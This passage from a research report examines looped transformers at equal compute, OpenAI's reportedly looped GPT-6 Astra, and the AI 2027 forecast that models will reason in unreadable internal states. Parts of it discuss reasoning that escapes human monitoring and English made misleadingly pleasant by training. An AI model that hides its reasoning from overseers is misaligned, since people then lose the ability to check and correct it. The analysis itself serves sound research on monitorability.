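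TRM's more modest claim was that a tiny recursive network can beat much larger models on hard puzzles. Its rating here is "gain real but narrow or small". Recursion helped a lot on Sudoku but very little on ARC, where an ordinary small transformer did about as well. Neither network can hold a conversation or take on an unfamiliar task without new training. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026), which describes an attempt to build the hierarchy into a small language model, notes that the original HRM was never designed to generate open-ended text. The original's puzzle results are therefore weak evidence of whether loops would help a language model.

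## Looped language models compared at equal compute, 2025 to 2026

The puzzle results did not show whether loops would help a language model. Since 2025, several groups have trained looped language models large enough to test this, and in 2026 researchers compared such models with ordinary transformers given the same amount of computation.

### Why theory favours loops

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists a thousand swaps of the cups. A person can follow the ball by updating its position after each swap, which takes a thousand sequential steps, but a transformer has the same number of layers however long the list is.

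William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer with fixed depth and limited precision can solve only problems that a highly parallel circuit of fixed depth can also solve. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, such a transformer can't follow the cups through arbitrarily long shuffles. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they showed that it can if it writes out a number of steps proportional to the length of the shuffle, but that it gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length.

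The 2025 paper *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* showed that loops can overcome the limit with far fewer passes, because each pass can combine neighbouring swaps or groups of swaps. With eight swaps, the first pass combines them into four pairs, the second makes two groups of four, and the third gives the overall result. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one pass, so a thousand swaps need about 10 passes and a million need about 20.

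These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights. They don't show that training will find those weights, or that looping is a better use of compute than enlarging the network. They also concern inputs that grow without limit. If each merge took two layers, an ordinary 80-layer transformer would have enough depth for about a trillion swaps, far more than it could read. Some problems can't be solved by merging steps this way, and the depth limit may matter much sooner for those.

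In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow chains of up to 11 relations, such as "the employer of the mother of". The models could handle somewhat longer chains, but became unreliable on even longer ones as errors persisted and built up. They also reached some right answers without working out every link.

### How the loop runs

The update rule of a looped transformer is

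h(r) = f(h(r−1)).

Here h(r) is the internal state of all the tokens after r passes, and f is the repeated block of layers. Many designs also put ordinary layers before and after the loop. With p layers before the loop, d inside it, l after it and k passes, each token goes through p + kd + l layers.

Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced in February 2025, has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it. With 32 passes through the loop, its depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although it stores the weights of only eight. It does about 16 times as much calculation per token as it would if it ran those eight layers once.

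The loop saves less memory than this suggests. Yang, Guo and colleagues explain in *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) that attention needs the keys and values of earlier tokens, and a standard implementation stores a separate set for every pass. The memory this takes grows with the number of passes, even though the number of weights doesn't. Answers also take longer, because each pass can start only after the previous one finishes.

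Looped models are also harder to train than ordinary stacks of layers. If one pass enlarges some part of the state by 10%, 32 passes enlarge it 21-fold, and training can break down. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) found in *Parcae* that the models in failed runs had learned to enlarge the state in this way. Their design multiplies the old state by a factor that always stays below one, and it trained stably at learning rates where earlier designs failed.

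### What the first large looped models achieved

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. With 32 passes through its loop, it solved about 42% of GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, and with one pass it solved almost none. This shows that Huginn depends on its loop, but not that a loop is the best way to get such a score, because an ordinary transformer would also fail with most of its layers removed.

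Ouro followed in October 2025. Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, running the whole stack of layers four times. They reported that these models matched ordinary ones with up to 12 billion parameters. Gao, Chen and colleagues later tested the reasoning versions in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026). These solved 50.8% and 62.5% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, while the ordinary Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 49.6%.

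Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta published in December 2024, loops differently. The model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of a written word, so each latent thought is another pass through the whole network. Training starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with latent ones. With the small GPT-2 model, Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for answering directly. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require planning, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%.

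The paper's ablation weakens the ProsQA result as evidence for latent thoughts. The model still scored 95.5% with the same gradual training but no latent thoughts. On GSM8K, the same change lowered the score to 21.6%, so the latent thoughts did contribute there.

### Why equal parameters mislead

As with the Universal Transformer, comparing Huginn and Ouro with ordinary models of the same parameter count makes them look better than they would at equal compute, because every pass adds computation in both training and use. Gao and colleagues argue that Ouro-2.6B should therefore be compared with an ordinary model of 2.6 × 4 = 10.4 billion parameters. By that standard, Ouro performs roughly as expected for its computation when it matches models of up to 12 billion parameters.

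One estimate puts Huginn's effective size at 112 billion parameters, which is its 3.5 billion parameters multiplied by 32 loops. This is too high, because only the middle four layers repeat. Geiping and colleagues, who built Huginn, put it at about 50 billion. By either estimate, Huginn uses a lot of compute for the scores it gets.

More recently, Prairie and colleagues trained a looped model with 770 million parameters that scored 25.1 on Core, a collection of language tests. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored 22.4, and one with 1.3 billion parameters scored 25.5. The looped model nearly matches the larger transformer, which has 1.7 times as many parameters, but uses about twice as much computation per token. It runs the middle third of its layers eight times, which takes about 3.3 times the computation of an unlooped model its size.

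### How much a repeated block is worth

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) compared looped models with ordinary ones by training 116 small models in which every token passed through 20 layers. In the ordinary models, all 20 layers were different. The looped models had two different layers at each end and filled the middle 16 places with eight layers run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. Models of the same width therefore did nearly the same amount of calculation but stored different numbers of weights.

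They then fitted a formula for the size of the ordinary model that would predict text equally well after training on the same data:

effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec.

N_once counts the weights outside the loop, N_rec counts those inside it, and r is the number of passes. Each pass would be as good as a new block of layers if φ were 1, and the extra passes would add nothing if it were 0. The measured value was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.53).

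For example, a network could have 200 million weights outside the loop and 200 million inside it, and run the loop four times. Since 4^0.46 is 1.89, it would predict text about as well as an ordinary network with 200 + 1.89 × 200 = 578 million weights. Running it would take as much compute as running an ordinary network with 200 + 4 × 200 = 1,000 million weights.

The rate depends on how the model is trained and how its passes connect. Developers often save computation by tracing errors back through only the later passes, a milder form of HRM's training shortcut. This lowered φ to 0.38. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel streams of information from pass to pass and mix them, raised φ to 0.65.

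| Passes through the block | Worth in separate blocks, φ = 0.46 | With shortened training, φ = 0.38 | With hyperconnections, φ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

The last column probably favors the looped models slightly, because the ordinary models in that comparison didn't get hyperconnections. The shortened training is less harmful than it looks, because the compute it saved went to training on more data, which made the looped models better at predicting text for the same training budget.

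Because these models were small, Schwethelm and colleagues trained one larger pair, with about 20 times their previous maximum compute, to see whether the gap would close with scale. The version with four passes still had a loss 0.061 nats higher than the other model's, which means about 6% higher perplexity.

Two other matched tests had similar results. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) compared a looped network, which runs three layers eight times, with an ordinary network of 24 separate layers. The ordinary network did better, with a perplexity of 9.49 and an average of 45.3% on ten language tests, against 10.28 and 44.8% for the looped one. An ordinary 12-layer network, which does half as much calculation, also beat the looped network, with 9.98 and 44.9%. The looped network's only advantage over the 12-layer one is that it stores a quarter as many layers.

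The other test uses latent thoughts somewhat like Coconut's. In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, Zeyi Huang, Xuehai He and colleagues (2026) describe a model that inserts one latent thought after each word, so it runs its layers twice per word. It got 67% of the benefit of doubling the layers in one test and 81% in another, with about 48% fewer parameters than a model with twice as many layers and no latent thoughts.

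### Calculation and stored knowledge

Results differ greatly between tasks, which averages don't show. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained looped and ordinary models on the same 336 billion tokens. The looped model in the table below stores 28 layers and runs the middle 12 eight times, for a total of 8 + 12 × 8 + 8 = 112 layers. It does as much calculation as the ordinary 112-layer model and about four times as much as the ordinary 28-layer one. The last column gives the share of the gap between the two ordinary models that the loop closes.

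| Test | 28 layers | 28 layers, looped | 112 layers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 29.1% | 62.0% | 64.2% | 94% |
| DROP (reasoning about a given passage) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 81% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 12.8% | 32.8% | 47.6% | 57% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.9% | 47.3% | 54.9% | 49% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 21.3% | 28.7% | 42.1% | 35% |
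| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 25.2% | 28.6% | 38.8% | 25% |

This is probably because facts take up space in the weights, and a loop adds no weights. Multi-step arithmetic can reuse the same operations, so repeating a block is nearly as good as adding new ones. Programming probably needs both stored facts and repeated operations. In this table, the looped model never beats the ordinary model with the same compute, but it comes close on grade-school maths with a quarter of the layers.

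Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks and sends each token to only a few of them. The looped model stored 8 billion parameters and the ordinary one 32 billion, again at equal compute. The looped model scored higher on GSM8K (83.6% to 80.8%) and DROP (59.7 to 56.8) and tied on MATH500. The ordinary model scored higher on the other seven tests, with its largest leads in trivia (59.0% to 51.0%) and programming (56.1% to 49.4%). They haven't repeated their runs with different random starting weights, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

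The smallest matched models don't show this split between calculation and knowledge. Schwethelm and colleagues found that looping hurt performance somewhat less on knowledge questions than on text prediction in general, and made no consistent difference on maths problems. Their models may have been too small for their maths scores to be informative.

Moving the loop from the whole stack, as in Ouro, to the middle layers, as in Huginn, raised the MATH500 score by 12 points at the same compute. Adding separate fast and slow states, as in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, gave no consistent benefit and lowered the MATH500 score by 7 points. However, both states shared one set of weights in this test, unlike in the original model.

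### Two passes or many

The strongest result in favour of loops comes from Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model built by Gao and colleagues with 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active for each token. It runs each layer only twice before moving on to the next (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). Their ordinary baseline had 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active. Loopie was behind at first, overtook the baseline after about 600 billion tokens of training, and was still ahead when the comparison ended at 800 billion. Looped models also did better at each of four smaller sizes.

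Gao and colleagues compared the models at equal training time on real chips rather than at an equal number of operations. Loopie stores fewer layers, which frees memory for larger batches and lets each chip work more efficiently, so it performs about 1.4 times as many operations as the baseline in the same time. This is a fair comparison for a developer who pays for chips by the hour, but Loopie's advantage depends on the hardware and software. The result is also weak evidence about reasoning, because the average covers eight multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

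Loopie's later scores, such as 92% on the 2024 AIME, are weaker evidence that looping helps, because no unlooped model received the same additional training. Before those scores, Loopie went through another training stage on two trillion tokens of worked examples and then reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose two passes because the benefit of each further pass shrank quickly. Yang and colleagues found a sharper limit when they trained four programming models with 7 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens.

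| Passes | SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports) | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 38.0 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6% | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4% | 34.3 |

A second pass raised the SWE-bench score by 21 points, but a third dropped it well below the single-pass score. The models had equal parameters and data but unequal compute, so the 21-point gain doesn't show that looping helps at equal compute. A shortcut probably contributed to the drop at the third pass. To run the passes in parallel, the software gives each token its neighbour's previous state instead of its own. This mismatch does about the same harm at every pass, while each added pass helps less. Ordinary sequential loops don't have this problem, and Huginn gained from many more passes.

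Prairie and colleagues ran their models for up to twice the average number of passes used in training, and the gains levelled off at about that average. This suggests that a user can't keep improving a finished model by letting it loop for longer.

Research on puzzle-solving networks suggests one reason late passes can be wasteful. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied networks whose internal state swings back and forth around a solution. Shrinking the swing a thousandfold takes about 66 passes if each pass leaves 90% of it, but ten if each pass leaves half. Removing the slow swing near the solution let the state settle sooner without changing the answer. But suppressing the swing too early lowered scores, so some of the motion was useful. It is unclear how far this applies to language models.

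Written reasoning can still help a model that loops. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the second pass raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 27.4% to 35.4%. Fine-tuning the two-pass model to write out its reasoning raised the score to 62.3%. They also report that written reasoning didn't help the model without a loop, which conflicts with most other results on chain of thought.

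### Adding a loop to a finished model

Adding a loop to an existing model takes much less compute than training a looped model from scratch. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, tested this on Qwen models, mostly by adding the loop during the short training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. They compared each looped model with an unlooped version that had the same training. Each score below is the average of the model's GSM8K and MATH-500 scores.

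| Model size | Unlooped twin | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Looping improved only the smallest model, and a much simpler change helped that model more. Small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they reach their output limit. A rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the limit, so that the model has to answer, raised the unlooped 0.8-billion-parameter model to about 54%. When both versions had this rule and the unlooped one could use the same compute for longer answers, the looped version still scored higher, 57.3% to 54.8%.

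The larger models had room to improve on harder tests. On a set of five tests that included AIME and difficult science questions, Sukthanker and Cameron estimated that the loop in the 4-billion-parameter model would have to add about 2.5 points to justify its extra compute. Its measured effect was zero, give or take 1.1 points.

The training budget may explain part of this failure. These loops were trained on at most half a billion tokens, while the successful conversions that Sukthanker and Cameron list used tens of billions. In one of those, the converted model beat an ordinary model given the same extra training, though it did worse than a larger one. But when Sukthanker and Cameron trained a 113-million-parameter model with a loop from the start, it still did worse than an ordinary model given the same training compute, with a prediction error of 3.289 nats compared with 3.250.

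### What separates the good results from the bad

| Comparison | Held equal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Compute | Ordinary models predict text better |
| Ciccone and colleagues | Compute and data | Ordinary model ahead |
| Sukthanker and Cameron, from scratch | Training compute | Ordinary model ahead |
| Huang and colleagues, mixture of experts | Compute and data | Ordinary model ahead on seven tests, looped on two, one tie |
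| Sukthanker and Cameron, loop added later | Compute per answer | Looped model ahead only at 0.8 billion parameters |
| Prairie and colleagues, looping or more data | Compute and parameters | Looped models ahead at the largest budgets |
| Gao and colleagues | Training time and data | Looped models ahead |
| Yang and colleagues | Parameters and data | Looped model ahead with two passes, behind with three or four |

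Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers held equal. Looping compares well when the number of parameters is fixed, but usually does worse than spending the same compute on more layers. Prairie and colleagues compared extra passes with extra training data for a model fixed at 370 million parameters. With the smallest amount of compute, extra data scored 16.8 on Core and looping scored 15.2. With four times as much compute, looping scored 20.1 and extra data 18.1. A small model gains less and less from further text, so looping becomes the better use of additional compute. But a developer with that much compute would normally train a larger model, which this comparison doesn't allow.

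Mixture-of-experts models may also suit loops better than dense ones. Both large comparisons in which loops did well used them. Huang and colleagues found that the average gap between looped and ordinary models was 5.0 points for dense networks and 1.7 for mixtures of experts. Mixture-of-experts models can store many facts without using all their weights on every token, which may partly make up for what a loop lacks. Sukthanker and Cameron cite another 2026 study in which looped mixtures of experts did better with compute, parameters and attention memory matched.

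### Verdict as of December 2026

This report grades the claim that loops give language models much stronger reasoning as "gain real but narrow or small". Four passes through a block predict text about as well as 1.9 separate blocks, but take as much compute to run as four. Better connections between passes may raise the 1.9 to about 2.5. Repeated layers helped nearly as much as new ones on grade-school maths, but only a quarter as much on trivia questions.

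Looping is therefore worthwhile where memory for weights is scarce, as on a phone, but usually not where a larger model fits. In Sukthanker and Cameron's tests, an unlooped 4-billion-parameter model scored 83%, compared with 48% for the looped 0.8-billion-parameter model, and took only 1.4 times as long per token.

Coconut's result on logic puzzles falls under "gain real but from another cause" because the training curriculum produced nearly all of the gain without any latent thoughts.

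How looped models compare with ordinary ones at equal compute could still change at larger scale. The largest matched comparisons involve ordinary models with about 30 billion parameters, and none tests looped and ordinary models after the same long course of reinforcement learning at equal compute. If loops help most with multi-step calculation, looped models should do best in that test.

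## GPT-6 Astra and the forecast of wordless reasoning, 2025 to 2026

On September 1, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built a loop into GPT-6 Astra, one of its largest models. The model reportedly runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces each token. OpenAI released it two days later. Many safety researchers connected the report with a 2025 forecast that leading AI systems would soon do much of their reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.

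### What *AI 2027* forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might overtake people. In the scenario, AI researchers at a fictional company make two breakthroughs in March 2027. One is "neuralese recurrence and memory", which lets a model carry its internal state forward from token to token and store long-term memories as lists of numbers. The other is a training method in which a model uses far more computation than usual on hard tasks, and its successor learns to reach the same results with less. The resulting system is a superhuman programmer, and 200,000 copies of it make the company's algorithms improve four times as fast.

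Outside the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues made a milder forecast. They expected the balance of neuralese's benefits and drawbacks to be much better by April 2027 than in 2025, when, as far as they knew, no leading company used it. They also thought models might instead reason in efficient artificial languages, in English that training had made misleadingly pleasant, or still in mostly honest English.

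The main drawback of neuralese is slower training. An ordinary transformer trains on all the words of a passage at once, but with neuralese the input for each word includes the internal state from the previous one, so the software has to process the words one at a time. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected this to matter less as companies devoted more of their training to reinforcement learning, in which a model has to generate text word by word anyway.

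### Seventeen bits and a thousandfold gain

*AI 2027* bases its case for neuralese on bandwidth, the amount of information that one step can pass to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits. The internal state behind that choice consists of several thousand numbers, typically of 16 bits each. With 4,000 numbers, it can hold 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 bits, about 3,900 times as much as the token. *AI 2027* estimates that neuralese could pass on over 1,000 times as much information as tokens do.

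The arithmetic is right, but reasoning wouldn't necessarily improve by anything like that factor, because attention already lets a model read thousands of internal numbers from every earlier token. The narrow channel runs from the last layers back to the first, as Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge. A result that appears only in the last layers has to go through a written token before the early layers can use it.

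How much a model loses by passing only one token to the next step depends on how much information that step requires. Tracking a ball under five cups takes only log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits per swap, which easily fits in one token, so the model just needs more steps. A model comparing hundreds of half-formed ideas would lose much more by reducing them to one token. But it can also write more tokens, and 1,000 of them can carry up to 16,600 bits.

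Written tokens also have an advantage. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to 7 as an intermediate result, it writes "7", and the next step starts from exactly 7. A list of numbers isn't rounded this way, so small errors can build up over a long chain.

*AI 2027* illustrates neuralese with Meta's Coconut experiment, which supports this caution. Coconut has this wider channel, but it did worse than written reasoning on grade-school maths, at least in a very small model.

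### A prediction site and a sceptic

Thirteen people on the prediction site Metaculus forecast when a model using neuralese recurrence would first be released to the public. In August 2025, their median date was June 19, 2027 (*When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released*, 2025). They put a 25% chance on a release before September 18, 2026, and a 10% chance on one after the start of 2030. Astra came out 15 days before the September 2026 date. If its reported loop counts as neuralese, it came earlier than the group expected, but not surprisingly so.

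Taylor Lunt, a programmer, published an explicitly opposing forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027, language models would still reason in text, most people in the field would agree that the models had hit a plateau, and AI would produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident.

Lunt nevertheless agrees with much of the diagnosis in *AI 2027*. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can't work through more than about 96 steps before producing a token. One of Lunt's examples is the Collatz rule, which halves even numbers and turns any odd number n into 3n + 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1. Lunt calls chain of thought a hack, and compares it to writing down one word every ten seconds and then forgetting everything else. The comparison exaggerates the loss, since attention keeps the earlier internal numbers available, and a model can write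 out all 111 steps. Lunt thought neuralese would help somewhat, but that deep thinking would need a different architecture that is hard to train.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development" told The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, the technique of the looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he didn't deny that the model has a loop.

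Other OpenAI researchers came closer to confirming the use of looping. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that they complained of undue alarm and said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

| Statement about Astra | Who has made it |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source; OpenAI researchers, as Kahn paraphrases them |
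| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, in public |
| It solves problems with fewer written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, in its release |
| How many layers repeat, and how often | Nobody in public |
| It carries its internal state from token to token, as in *AI 2027* | Nobody in public |

Recurrent depth differs from the neuralese recurrence in *AI 2027*. A looped transformer repeats layers while it works on one token, then writes the token and starts again, so it can still process all the words of a training text in parallel. Neuralese recurrence passes the model's internal state to the next token, so a model could reason for hours without writing anything.

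Pachocki's figure suggests that Astra still depends heavily on written reasoning. If GPT-4 took 100 steps in sequence per token, for example, Astra would take at most 200. Writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning would let Astra take up to a million steps in sequence, and nearly all of that depth would come from the writing.

The figure doesn't show how much Astra loops, though, because a network that runs 25 layers eight times has the same depth as one that runs 200 separate layers once.

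Kahn describes the technique as a way to use less computing power for each prompt. A loop by itself uses more computing power, but it can save money if it lets the company run a model with fewer weights or if the model then writes fewer tokens.

### How much better Astra is

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model from July, and with models from other companies. The table also includes two Anthropic models as a rough check on how quickly scores were rising elsewhere.

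| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work on a command line) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 21.4% | 52.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 44.5% | 55.8% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 69.9% | 67.4% |
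| AutomationBench (office automation) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 17.4% | 31.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer's screen and mouse) | 65.7% | 72.6% | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 65.7 |

Astra's gains over Sol vary widely. OpenAI gives percentage scores for both models on 29 tests of ability, excluding ARC-AGI-3, which the two ran under different harnesses. The median gain is about 7 points. Eight gains exceed 20 points, mostly in cybersecurity and long tasks that involve tools, and nine are below 3 points. Some of the small gains are on tests that Sol had nearly solved, but the gain on DeepSWE was also small, even though Sol's score left plenty of room for improvement.

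OpenAI chose those tests and built several of them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models commercially, evaluated Astra independently. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra level with Sol on its general index. Astra gained 6 points on a broad test of academic knowledge and made up far fewer answers, but lost 2 or 3 points in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. On the company's index of programming agents, Astra scored 67, two points above Sol, and used a third of the tokens.

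By September 29, Astra led Sol by about 6 points on the same company's general index, calculated from figures in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). The company had revised some of the index's tests in the meantime, which probably explains most of the change. Astra's lead over its predecessor on "general intelligence" was therefore between zero and 6 points, depending on which tests were averaged.

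Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, had a similar impression after using Astra for several days. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), he calls it the best model he had used and says it is strongest in graphics and computer use. But he found that it "doesn't pull ahead by leaps and bounds" on the programming index. He also cautions that tests with a shared harness may understate the performance of a model that its developer trained mainly with another one.

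Astra appears to exceed the earlier trend in some areas. It scored 39.0% on exploits for software flaws from the previous three months, compared with Sol's 5.5%. It also helped with new mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

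Composite measures, where a broad jump should also appear, don't show one. Progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, around the time reasoning models arrived. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR sees no new break in 2026 in either this index or a second one. Astra's general gains thus continued an already steep trend.

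### Other possible causes of the gains

OpenAI has published no ablation of Astra's loop. Its release credits "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" together and doesn't mention recurrence at all.

Several other changes could explain much of the improvement. Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest, using over 100,000 graphics chips, according to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026), an article from an AI software company. OpenAI says it trained the model specifically for professional software. Raschka mentions reports that OpenAI had bought tens of thousands of Macs for reinforcement learning, which would fit Astra's strength in operating a screen and mouse.

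Anthropic's benchmark scores suggest that gains like Astra's don't require a loop. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, scores rose by 31 points on Terminal-Bench Science and 14 on AutomationBench, compared with 42 and 23 from Sol to Astra. Nobody has reported a loop in Fable 5.1, but Anthropic doesn't publish its designs, so it could have one.

GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. It scored 4 points higher on Artificial Analysis' general index and came within a point of Astra at less than a quarter of the cost per task. OpenAI is unlikely to have pretrained a new network in a week. It more likely trained an existing one further, which was enough to produce a gain comparable to Astra's lead over the July model.

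### The sudden improvement in pretraining

The best evidence about causes came in November, when OpenAI published data on its base models, the networks before reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other methods only put that intelligence to use.

His measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower value is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI tested its models on code from its own projects that was kept out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4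 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics. Since e^−0.91 is 0.40 and e^−0.76 is 0.47, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

Most of the improvement is recent. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data on 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but would take about one at the later rate.

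The factor of seven is less certain than the change of direction. OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the progress before 2026, but it couldn't have caused a break in 2026.

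Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning can't explain the fall in pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on it. But attributing the fall to "pretraining" leaves open whether a recurrent loop contributed. Architecture affects how well a base model predicts text, as do its data, size and training compute. If OpenAI added a loop and it worked, part of its effect would appear in the loss curve.

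The timing is evidence against the loop being the main cause. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's base models hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The bend in METR's fitted trend comes about seven months before Astra, and the press has reported recurrence only in Astra.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation that does not require a loop. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. The explanation fits the dates well, but it is a guess about a secretive company. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation, which would show how much of the drop came from larger runs.

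The composite indices also show no acceleration to match the faster fall in loss. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. For example, if newer models predict text much better but gain less from writing at length, their final scores would rise more slowly than their loss falls.

### The case for the loop

The strongest evidence that recurrence mattered is that Astra writes less than Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps, and on programming tasks it used a third as many tokens. A network that does more work on each token should need fewer tokens. Astra's gains were also large on long tasks and small on science questions, which resembles open experiments where loops helped with calculation much more than with stored facts.

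Both observations have other explanations. Reinforcement learning can reward short answers, and a stronger base model may need fewer steps. The saving was also uneven. On Artificial Analysis' general index, Astra used only about 10% fewer output tokens than Sol, whereas a loop that runs on every token would probably shorten reasoning on all kinds of tasks. Reinforcement learning could account for the unevenness, since it too helps most on long tasks with checkable results. Pachocki also expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", which suggests that he sees other causes for the trend towards unwritten reasoning.

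If Astra runs its whole network twice, and the rates that Schwethelm and colleagues measured in small models apply, looping would improve it as much as making it 40% to 60% larger. That would be useful, but companies routinely change model size by more than that between generations. The estimate would be too low if OpenAI has found a much better kind of loop, or if loops help more during long reinforcement learning.

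It is more likely than not that most of Astra's improvement came from a larger and better pretraining run and from reinforcement learning on long tasks. The evidence for this is indirect, and OpenAI could overturn the conclusion by publishing a single table of results.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would compare a model that has a loop with one that doesn't, using the same data, training computation and reinforcement learning for both. OpenAI probably ran small versions of this test before committing to the design. Running Astra with fewer passes would be much less informative, because a network trained with a loop fails without it, as Huginn did.

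Outsiders could look for evidence of extra depth by giving both models problems they must answer without writing any reasoning. If Sol could follow chains of up to six relations and Astra chains of up to twelve, while the two recalled single facts equally well, extra depth would be a good explanation. If Astra improved just as much on single facts, better pretraining would be the more natural explanation. Even the first result would not prove that Astra has extra depth, because training can also teach a network to use its existing layers more efficiently.

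Pachocki's promised description of the architecture would also help, especially if it included the number of passes and the first model that used them. If the loop was first used in GPT-5.3, then the fall in loss began with the loop, and the argument from timing would support the opposite conclusion.

### Verdicts as of December 2026

| Claim | Timing | Mechanism | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: neuralese becomes worthwhile by April 2027 | Not yet due | A related loop reported, but not one that runs from token to token | Not measured |
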